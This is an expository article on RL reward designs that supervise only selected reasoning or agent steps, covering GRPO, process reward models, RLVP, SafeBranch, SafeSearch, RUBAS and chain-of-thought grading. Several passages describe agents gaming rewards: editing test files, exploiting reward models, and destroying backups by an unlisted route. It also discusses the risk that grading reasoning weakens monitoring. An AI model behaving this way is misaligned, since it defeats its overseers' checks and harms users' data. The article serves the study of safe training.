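# Hybrid reward schemes that limit step supervision to chosen steps

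## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the reason to supervise only some steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can depend on the final result, the quality of the steps, or both. A hybrid scheme with selective step supervision rewards the result and also rewards or penalizes steps, but only certain ones. Its designer has to choose those steps and decide how much their scores should count relative to the result.

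### The terms, on one sum

Take the problem 16/64 + 1/4, whose answer is 1/2, and suppose a model writes this:

| Step | What the model writes | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The digit 6 stands above and below the line in 16/64, so cross it out. That leaves 1/4. | No |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2/4 = 1/2, so the answer is 1/2. | Yes |

The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong because crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. It happens to work for 16/64, which does equal 1/4, but it turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32.

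The *policy* is the model being trained, which chooses each step given the problem and the steps so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, so this rollout earns the full mark, say 1. A *step reward*, or process reward, is a reward or penalty for a single step, and a reviewer who read step 1 would penalize it. People cannot read every rollout in a large training run, so developers often train a *process reward model* (PRM) on a set of step labels and use it to score the steps of new rollouts. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to a whole solution.

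*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of PRM. One learns whether a step is correct, and the other learns how much a step is likely to contribute to a right final answer. The two kinds could score step 1 of the sum above differently. The step is incorrect, but it leads straight to 1/2, so a PRM of the second kind could score it highly.

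### Group-relative training and silent groups

Much current work on hybrid rewards builds on group-relative training, or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each rollout against the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

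Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its *advantage*. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy attempts the sum four times. Two rollouts reach 1/2, one of them by crossing out the 6s, and the other two get the answer wrong. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The rollout that crosses out the 6s gets the same advantage as the sound one, and so does each of its steps, because GRPO on outcome rewards gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. This limitation is one of two that motivate *VeriGate* (2026), a method for adding step rewards to GRPO.

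The other limitation appears when all four rollouts reach 1/2. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Standard implementations, including *SCOPE-RL* (2026), then set the advantage to zero. A group whose rollouts all have the same outcome reward is a *silent group*. The policy learns nothing from this one, even though one rollout contains an obvious mistake. It also learns nothing from a group of four failures, even if one of them failed because of a single slip.

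Silent groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, become more common as a policy improves, because it solves more of its training tasks on every attempt. The open-source training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards silent groups until the batch is full. This keeps the learning signal steady, and in the DAPO experiments training reached the same performance sooner. But it also throws away anything a reviewer could have learned from the discarded rollouts.

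GRPO can also take step rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*'s process-supervision version, a PRM scores every step and the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end, so training can reinforce one step of a rollout and discourage another.

### What the early comparisons found

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model started from a prompt with five worked examples and then learned from final answers alone. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process-based because a person supplied every step. Their final-answer error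 rates were similar, at 23.5% for outcome-based training and 22.3% for imitation. When a reward model picked the best of 96 samples, the rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

However, the outcome-trained version more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. When human annotators checked solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained version and 11.4% of those from the imitator, with no reward model involved. One outcome-trained solution correctly arrived at 12 face masks after asserting that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The paper's headline comparison is between the lowest rate it credits to reinforcement learning directly on final answers, 12.4%, and the lowest for a process-based method, 3.8%.

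The 12.4% reasoning error belongs to the version that had never trained on human-written reasoning. In the same table, a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a reasoning error of 3.7% when a reward model chose among its samples. So outcome training did not ruin reasoning that was already sound. The annotations were also noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters must agree that there is an error, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

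Uesato and colleagues also found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels they had trained on (77%). They suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they warned that mathematics may be a favorable case, since wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this. When the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, a model that predicts outcomes well must carry information about the steps, but it need not when the two are only loosely connected. The extreme case is an *outcome-neutral rule*, one whose violation does not determine whether the task succeeds. For example, if an agent breaks such a rule by reading a private file on its way to a correct fix,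 no outcome reward will teach it to stop.

About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels, but it compared reward models rather than policies. The OpenAI researchers used models built on GPT-4 and tested them on MATH, a harder set of problems. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, a reward model picked one, and the researchers checked its final answer. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of a 500-problem subset. The PRM beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the candidates increased. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

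The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small reward models that all learned from the same solutions, labeled by the large PRM instead of by people. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues thought the earlier tie arose because a little step supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had used only a little. The large PRM was trained on about 800,000 step labels.

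Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. A PRM that chooses well among finished solutions is harder to rely on as a training reward, because the policy will learn to produce whatever flawed steps the PRM scores highly. To avoid this problem, called reward hacking, DeepSeek used no learned reward models, whether outcome or process, in the reasoning training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly finds that PRMs are often better for choosing among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can beat them.

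Theory does not settle the matter either. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a fixed dataset with outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from one with step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the data cover the situations and actions the new policy will meet, that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers, and that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. The last assumption is strong for reasoning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves exponential lower bounds for some outcomes that are not sums, such as a task that succeeds only if every step does. For policies that gather their own data, as in GRPO, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap between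 outcome and step rewards.

### The ceiling argument

Even if step labels help, cost is one reason not to label every step. A more interesting reason is that requiring reviewers to approve every step may limit the policy to what they understand.

1. Every step needs a reviewer's approval to earn its reward.
2. A reviewer approves the steps they can follow and find sound. An *unfamiliar step*, one the reviewer cannot judge, does not get approval, whether it is sound or flawed.
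3. A rollout that uses a sound but unfamiliar method therefore scores below one that uses a familiar method.
4. Training makes the lower-scoring method rarer. Once the policy stops trying it, the method has no further chance to prove its worth.
5. The policy ends up with the methods its reviewers already understood.

Uesato and colleagues use computer chip layout to illustrate what might be lost by rewarding individual steps. Engineers can train a system to lay out chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the finished design. To reward each placement, they would need a reviewer with detailed expert knowledge of chip layout, and the system could hardly become much better than that reviewer.

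DeepSeek started from a related hypothesis, that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for a fixed output format, and with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce large gains where answers are easy to check. It is weaker evidence that requiring human approval of each step limits performance, because DeepSeek's concern was about imitating human solutions. Approval is a looser constraint than imitation, since a reviewer can recognize a good step that they would never have thought of. DeepSeek's later model provides a closer test. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the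 reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Point 2 is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because a reviewer could let unfamiliar steps through. But that reviewer would also let through any that are flawed.

### The case for rewarding steps

Supporters of step supervision accept most of this mechanism and see it as an advantage. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, describes the alignment benefit as training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". The experiments trained reward models to recognize such reasoning, so this was a prediction about the policy itself. Lightman and colleagues add that outcomes are an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that a model may learn to exploit the gap. They also claim that step supervision has a *negative* alignment tax,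 meaning the safer method performed better, but say they do not know how far this holds outside mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its reward is their total satisfaction, it can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for later shifting the users' preferences. Uesato and colleagues also warn that written steps may not represent the computation inside the network, so approving the text is not quite the same as approving the reasoning.

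The reason to supervise some steps and leave others to the outcome is that neither the oversight argument nor the ceiling argument applies equally to every step. The oversight argument is strongest where a reviewer can tell good steps from bad ones but the outcome doesn't show the difference. The ceiling argument applies where the reviewer can't tell them apart.

### A formula for the mixture

One formula covers the whole family of schemes:

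R = O + λ · Σ m_t · c_t

R is the reward for a rollout and O is its outcome reward. The sum runs over the steps t. The label c_t is the verdict on step t, and m_t is 1 if the scheme supervises that step and 0 if it does not. The weight λ sets how much the verdicts count. The scheme is pure outcome supervision if every m_t is 0, and it supervises every step as well as the outcome if every m_t is 1. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate case that labels every k-th step, regardless of what the step contains.

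Let c_t be −1 for a step the reviewer rejects and 0 for any other, and let λ be 0.5. If the scheme supervises step 1 of the digit-crossing rollout, that rollout's reward drops from 1 to 0.5. In a group with three sound, correct rollouts, the rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The group now provides a training signal, with an advantage of about +0.58 for each sound rollout and −1.73 for the digit-crossing one.

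Lowering λ to 0.01 changes the rewards to 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and λ cancels out. This holds when the step penalty is part of the reward before normalization, as it is here. In a group where some rollouts fail, λ does affect the advantages. With the earlier outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the penalized rollout has an advantage of +0.30 at λ = 0.5 and about +0.99 at λ = 0.01.

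This changes the ceiling argument for a mixed scheme. Suppose the penalized rollout used a sound method that the reviewer could not follow. If every familiar attempt at the task fails, the unfamiliar method still scores higher than they do as long as λ times the number of rejected steps is less than 1. If the familiar attempts succeed too, it gets the full −1.73 however small λ is. The outcome reward therefore protects new methods only on tasks that nothing else solves, and not on easy tasks, where a policy might first try them. To protect them on easy tasks, a designer has to use m_t to exempt the step from the penalty.

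The rule that sets m_t is the *trigger*. There are four main kinds:

- A safety-rule trigger supervises steps that break a stated rule, as in *RLVP* (2026), where the penalty falls on outcome-neutral violations and the outcome reward goes on driving the task.
- An error or silent-outcome trigger supervises steps where a checker flags a mistake, or turns step rewards on when the outcome rewards carry no signal, as *VeriGate* does.
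- A confidence trigger supervises steps where a model's confidence is low.
- A labeler's-choice trigger supervises the steps that the person reviewing them feels able to judge, and that person leaves the others blank.

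## Penalizing only steps that break a safety rule

A program can judge some steps without an expert. For example, if a company forbids its phone agent from calling customers after 9 p.m., a program can check the time of every call. A late call may settle a billing dispute just as well as an early one, but a safety-rule trigger penalizes it regardless of the outcome.

The main example is *RLVP* (July 2026), which concerns agents that make phone calls and handle support tickets for people. It starts from the observation that a program can easily check whether an agent called a bank before collecting the customer's account details, but not whether the conversation with the bank is going well. Penalties for bad actions are therefore easier to compute and more reliable than rewards for progress.

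### How the reward works

A *rule engine* checks each action, given the state of the environment just before it. The engine is an ordinary program that always returns the same result for the same input. When an action breaks a rule, the training system applies a penalty of −λ to that action's tokens, the word fragments in which the model wrote it. An action that meets an obligation receives a credit of +β. For example, under the rule "read a file before overwriting it", overwriting an unread file receives −λ, and reading the file first receives +β. The outcome reward is unchanged.

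In the digit-crossing example, the penalty lowered the reward of the whole rollout, so the two sound steps were penalized too. Here the penalty applies only to the action that breaks the rule. *RLVP* tested the effect of this placement on a set of chained file-handling tasks. Combining the same rule rewards into a single score per rollout doubled the number of rollouts the policy needed to reach the target success rate.

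The training system also normalizes the outcome rewards and the rule scores separately before it combines them. Suppose the outcomes in a group are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and one of the successful rollouts breaks a rule at λ = 0.01. With a single combined reward, that rollout had an advantage of +0.99, so the violation barely lowered it. If the rule scores of −0.01, 0, 0 and 0 go through the GRPO formula on their own, the rollout gets −1.73 for the violation, however small λ is. A designer who wants a gentler rule has to reduce the weight of the whole rule channel, because reducing λ alone has an effect only if the group also contains credits.

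### Why a penalty still teaches in a silent group

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so *RLVP* asks where those differences come from. Write the reward of a rollout as R = O + βΦ, where Φ is its score for the steps along the way and β is the weight on that score. The variance of the rewards in a group G is then

Var_G(R) = Var_G(O) + β² · Var_G(Φ) + 2β · Cov_G(O, Φ)

In a silent group, O has zero variance, so its covariance with Φ is also zero. Only β² · Var_G(Φ) remains, which is positive whenever the rollouts differ in their step scores.

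Say an agent attempts the same bug fix four times and fails the hidden test each time. In two of the attempts it edits the test file, which a rule forbids. With a penalty of 1, the rule scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The policy learns nothing about fixing the bug, but it learns not to edit the test file. The same happens when all four attempts succeed.

A penalty also gives no training signal if every rollout breaks the rule equally often or none does. *RLVP* predicts that this will be rare early in training, when bad actions are common but not universal. A useful signal of progress is much harder to find. In software repair, a natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests the agent has fixed. Of 48 such tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, two-thirds had only one failing test, which makes this measure identical to the outcome. On the others,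 a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 156 rollouts, so a reward for progress would have given no training signal.

A second software-repair experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on bugs that it almost never solved. With outcome rewards alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt at both the start and end of training. With penalties and credits for good engineering habits, the figure rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in the other. Some of this increase is circular, since the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. The drop in penalized habits, such as repeating a command that had just failed, is better evidence of improvement, though neither version learned to fix the bugs.

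### The TerminalBench result

The strongest test of the penalty on a real benchmark used TerminalBench, where each step is a shell command that the agent runs in an isolated container. The rule engine flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. *RLVP* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with five independent training runs (seeds) per method.

| Per episode (one rollout) | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
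| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell almost sixfold, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less. It is less clear whether the penalty lowered the success rate. The gap in success is smaller than the spread between seeds, but it is a fifth of the outcome-only success rate, and five seeds are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The model also solves only about one task in ten, so it has few successful shortcuts to give up. *RLVP* acknowledges that the benefit still needs testing on a capable model.

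The paper's other evidence comes from system-administration and customer-service tasks built for the study, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Models trained only on outcomes solved these tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty channel brought violations close to zero and kept success high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

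### Four design rules, and the collapse into inaction

*RLVP*'s first design rule is to penalize actions, never a lack of progress. A model can easily avoid a penalty for "unproductive steps" by taking no steps at all.

Penalties for bad steps should be combined with an outcome reward, which gives the model an incentive to act. *RLVP* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof step. When the reward consisted only of a penalty for steps that produced an error, success collapsed to roughly zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress prevented the collapse in one run out of three. Reward signals without any penalty avoided it in every run.

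An outcome reward may not protect against this if it seldom varies. When every attempt at a task fails, the penalty can again be the only thing the policy learns from, even though the scheme still includes an outcome reward. Before adding a penalty, a designer should therefore check how often all attempts in a group get the same outcome reward, and include tasks that the policy sometimes solves.

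The third design rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for complying, so that the policy has a behavior to learn as well as one to avoid. The fourth is to check that the policy can reach the compliant behavior and can't game the check. Credits reinforce only behavior the policy already produces. In one task, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file, and a write without permission appeared to succeed but did nothing. The base model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended at zero success. A single scripted demonstration was enough to reach perfect success on new instances. The full recipe therefore starts with a few demonstrations, and it fades out the rule rewards once the policy complies.

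The warning about gaming means that the policy cannot serve as its own reviewer. In a customer-service setting, *RLVP* replaced the rule engine with a critic that was the same model as the policy. The critic caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Yet a policy trained on its penalties averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. With the rule engine, the policy averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. A critic with frozen weights did equally badly, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the 6% of reports that were false, which suggests that a critic can be good at finding violations and still be too inaccurate to train against.

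Even exact rules can hurt training. On τ-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service, *RLVP* tried generic rules such as "confirm before calling", and within a few iterations the model stopped making the risky calls. Rules drawn from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this collapse but never beat outcome-only training on average. With one set of these rules, the training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for the outcome reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no rule could specify that without specifying the task itself.

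This result is in tension with the advice to penalize violations of outcome-neutral rules. The generic rules on τ-bench also had no bearing on success, yet they ruined the policy. The important factor seems to be whether the agent can comply without giving up actions that the task requires. An agent can nearly always repair a server without dropping a database, but an airline agent can't do its job if it never changes a booking.

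### How far to trust these results

Someone has to think of the rules, and *RLVP* uses hand-written ones. On the chained file tasks, training was almost as efficient with three general rules built from tags that mark each tool as observing, changing, verifying or finishing. Finding rules automatically in less orderly environments remains an open problem.

Bojie Li, one of the two authors, works at Pine AI, whose product makes phone calls on its users' behalf, so the company has an interest in the approach. The experiments did not include live calls. According to the acknowledgements, the authors directed and reviewed the work by voice, while a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing.

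The paper's claims don't always match its numbers. One chart's heading gives three seeds, but its caption gives five. The paper calls the rule engine "decisive on every seed" in the comparison with the self-critic, yet the rule engine's success rate there was 0.33 ± 0.47 over three seeds, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. The reduction in violations on TerminalBench deserves more weight than this comparison because it is large relative to the variation between seeds. Replication by another group with a stronger model would be more useful than further tests on the paper's own tasks.

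### Scoring an action, a query or a whole rollout

A rule engine can easily identify which step to penalize when the action itself breaks a rule, but some violations appear only later. For example, if a household robot finishes its task with the tap still running, a check at the end can detect the hazard but not the step at which the robot should have turned the tap off.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) address this in *SafeBranch* with simulated household robots. They argue that a few steps decide whether a rollout is safe, so training should concentrate on those. When the simulator's checks find a violation, a separate model, GPT-4o, locates the responsible step if necessary and writes brief feedback. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's model proposes another action using the feedback. The researchers then delete the feedback and keep the unsafe and safe actions as a pair,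 both taken in the same situation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs instead of numerical rewards, makes the safe action more likely relative to the unsafe one.

After training on 475 such pairs, the robot safely completed nine of the 32 test tasks, up from one. When the same training objective contrasted whole safe and unsafe rollouts instead, the robot completed none safely. This is good evidence that locating the step helps. The evidence that contrasting the two actions helps is weaker, because a model that only imitated safe behavior completed seven tasks safely. Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to select the best version of each model, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained models.

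Improving safety reduced overall task success from 0.656 to 0.594 on those tasks. On a variant with unfamiliar target objects, safe completions rose from 0.048 to 0.469, while overall success fell from 0.803 to 0.694. The method also depends on a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier state, and an agent can't do that after a real action such as placing a phone call.

For a search agent, the risky step is often the query. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that language models gave harmful answers more often when they could search, especially after unsafe queries. No simple program can tell whether a query is safe, so a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judges each one. On harmful prompts, a safe query scores +1 and an unsafe one −3.5. The training system multiplies this score by 0.01, and each later query counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An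 unsafe final answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores between 1 and 4, depending on its helpfulness. A first unsafe query therefore subtracts 0.035 from the reward, while the best and worst final answers differ by 5.5.

That small term still made a difference. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
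| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Safety reward on the final answer, no query reward | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety reward on the final answer and on queries | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, was 54.9% both with the full reward and with training on correct answers only. Blocking unsafe queries at run time, without new training, left the harmful rates at 30.5%, 31.1% and 84.7%.

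Part of the improvement came from searching less. The agent trained only on correct answers searched on 63% to 73% of the harmful prompts, while the fully trained agent searched on 5% to 22%. This is a mild form of the retreat into inaction, but not searching is often appropriate for these prompts, and the safe answers became more helpful on two of the three prompt sets. A more serious concern is that GPT-OSS-20B supplied both the training labels and the final safety scores, so the agent may have learned some of that model's errors in judging safety, and the evaluation would not reveal them.

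*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole rollout instead of supervising selected steps. GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for each task under four headings: safe choice of tools, safe tool arguments, a safe response, and helpfulness. Programs check every item except whether the agent refused, which a model judges. The score for each heading is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of its items that were met, and the rubric reward is a weighted average of the four scores.

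Suppose an agent issuing a refund also opens a stranger's record, and so meets only half of the items for safe tool choice. That heading scores 0 and the other three score 1, which averages to 0.75 if the weights are equal. An agent that meets every safety item but only half of the helpfulness items also gets 0.75, so a privacy breach and a half-finished job lower the reward equally. Loye and colleagues reduce this problem by giving critical items more weight and by making some non-negotiable, so that breaking one gives the whole heading a penalty score. But the reward is still one number for the rollout, and GRPO applies it to every step.

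The broad checklist nevertheless cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler reward for refusing harmful requests and using safe tools cut it to 24.2%. On Qwen3-14B the scores were much closer, at 24.8% with the checklist and 26.4% with the simpler reward. In tests that removed one heading at a time, removing the response heading reduced safety the most, by 12.0 points, compared with 5.7 for the tool-choice heading. Penalizing only forbidden tool calls would miss much of what the response heading contributed.

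The four schemes have different starting points and measure different things, so the figures below can't rank them.

| Scheme | What it scores | Comparison | Safety result | Task performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RLVP* | Single actions | Outcome-only training | Violations per episode, 3.71 to 0.66 | Success, 0.122 to 0.097 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two actions at one step | Untrained model | Safe completions, 0.031 to 0.281 | Success, 0.656 to 0.594 |
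| Zhan and colleagues | Search queries and the final answer | Training on correct answers only | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT, 36.3% to 0.2% | TriviaQA accuracy, 54.9% to 54.9% |
| Loye and colleagues | The whole rollout | Untrained model | Average risk, 52.7% to 15.9% | Tool-calling accuracy, 83.7% to 79.5% |

### What a list of forbidden actions leaves free

A rule list leaves the policy free to use any method that breaks no rule, but it also permits any harmful step that nobody thought to list.

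Suppose an agent has to find out why a program crashes on certain customer records. In three attempts it reads the code near the crash. In the fourth it copies a record that causes the crash and keeps cutting the copy in half until only the few characters responsible are left. All four attempts find the fault. A reviewer who has never seen this technique might withhold approval from the fourth attempt, and under the scheme in the previous section its advantage would be −1.73. If the rules instead forbid only deleting customer data, editing tests and contacting customers, all four attempts get a rule score of 0, and training does not discourage the new method.

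The agent's freedom to choose its methods depends on how carefully the rules are written. If the engine flags every delete command without checking whose data the agent is deleting, it will penalize the halving technique even when the agent is working on a copy. Credits can also narrow the choice of methods, because rewarding test runs favors workflows that run the tests often. *RLVP* found that such generic credits could limit performance once the policy had mastered the task, and that constant pressure to comply led to needlessly long episodes.

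Fading out the rule rewards eases that pressure, but violations could return. No other reward encourages the model to follow an outcome-neutral rule, so further training on outcomes could teach it to break the rule again if doing so makes success even slightly easier. A designer who removes the penalty should therefore keep counting violations.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk, under rules that forbid recursive deletion and dropping a database. It succeeds in all four attempts. In two, it deletes the backup folder with a forbidden command. In another, it destroys every backup by overwriting it with an empty file, which uses no forbidden command. In the last, it clears temporary files. With a penalty of 1 per rollout, the rule scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, so the attempt that overwrote the backups gets an advantage of +1, the same as the harmless one. The penalty has reinforced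 an unlisted way of doing the same damage. Applying the penalty only to the forbidden command's tokens would avoid directly rewarding the overwrite, but nothing would discourage it, and the agent could easily switch to it once deletion was penalized.

A rule about effects closes this gap. "The number of readable backups must not fall" covers deletion, overwriting and any other route to the same loss, without prescribing how the agent should free the space. Lee and colleagues rely on simulator checks that work similarly when inspecting a room's final state for remaining hazards. Someone still has to realize that the backups matter, and the environment has to expose enough of its state for a program to check them.

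Training may also teach a general caution that carries over to harms outside the list, but the evidence is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' study, the robots' training transferred to new objects and to a second simulator with different kinds of hazard, where overall accuracy in handling hazards rose from 0.274 to 0.438. The gains in that simulator were uneven. Accuracy on property damage rose from 0.034 to 0.428, but accuracy on fall and trip hazards, for which the method had produced no training pairs, rose only from 0 to 0.078. Loye and colleagues also warn that their trained agents may fail on new attacks outside the categories used in training, and they recommend monitoring and human confirmation of high-impact actions.

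### Penalizing actions or penalizing written reasoning

An agent usually writes reasoning before it acts, so a designer could penalize the text in which it plans a violation. This would catch the plan before any damage is done. It might also catch harms that nobody had listed. For example, it could catch the agent in the disk example if the agent wrote that emptying the backups was the quickest way to free space.

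A plan in the text is poor evidence of a violation. One agent may write that it could edit the test file and then decide against it, while another may edit the file without comment. Penalizing the text punishes the first agent and misses the second, whereas checking the file judges both correctly. Training against a reviewer of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can also make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitoring.

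OpenAI addresses this concern in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, which proposes that developers document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and sets out initial guidelines. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. Together, these recommendations favor judging a model's actions over its reasoning.

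The statement describes what developers should do during reinforcement learning, not deployment, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's graders never see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by an AI safety organization, notes that graders did have access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

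Monitors can still read reasoning that is kept from graders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look for mistakes and unsafe behavior in both reasoning and actions. A monitor can alert a person or stop a run without feeding a score into the reward. For the disk-cleaning agent, the rule engine could sensibly penalize the loss of backups while a monitor checks the reasoning for dangers that the rules don't cover.

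Loye and colleagues take an intermediate position. Their reward includes a penalty of 0.6 when the reasoning trace in the final response is empty, because a policy might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. The penalty depends only on whether the trace contains text, so it may keep the policy writing out its reasoning but can't ensure that the reasoning is honest.

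Choosing which steps to penalize is fairly easy with agents because their actions leave a record that a program can check. A model that solves arithmetic in prose has no separate action to penalize, since a bad step such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is itself part of the written reasoning. A designer who doesn't want to grade private reasoning can still score the solution that the model writes for its reader. Another option is to have the model work in a formal language such as Lean, where each proof step is an action that a program accepts or rejects.

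## Using step rewards only where an error is flagged or the outcome gives no signal

The usual way to check mathematics written in prose is with a process reward model (PRM), a neural network that makes mistakes. Several research groups have tried to limit the damage by using the PRM only in certain cases, such as when an attempt has failed or when every attempt at a task has the same result.

### Averaging the two rewards everywhere

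The simplest hybrid is not selective at all. It gives every rollout a weighted average of its step score P and its outcome reward O:

R = w · P + (1 − w) · O

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested several values of the process weight w. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on the GSM8K word problems. They checked steps with a program that compared each calculation with the worked solution in the dataset, instead of using a PRM. P was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

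| Process weight w | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |

Accuracy rises with the process weight except at 0.1, where it is lower than with no step reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict at that setting. Each result comes from a single training run, so the dip may also be chance. Another possible cause is GRPO's normalization. It cancels w, as it did λ earlier, in groups where the outcome gives no signal, so a process weight of 0.1 has as much influence there as one of 0.9.

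The higher accuracy did not always come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, the share of logically valid solutions was 0.22 with process rewards only, 0.40 with outcome rewards only and 0.60 with w = 0.9. Their table contradicts the abstract, in which Palandye and colleagues credit process-only training with higher step validity. The process-only model also wrote much longer solutions than necessary.

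Matching steps to a reference solution is also a strict form of the approval that the ceiling argument warns about. Suppose four boxes each hold 15 pencils and 10 pens, and the question asks for the total number of items. The reference solution calculates 60 pencils, 40 pens and 100 items. A policy that adds 15 and 10 first and then multiplies 25 by 4 also gets the correct total, but if the program credits only the 100, the policy's step score is 0.5. With w = 0.9, its reward is 0.55. A policy that copies the first two reference steps and then gets the total wrong receives a higher reward, 0.60.

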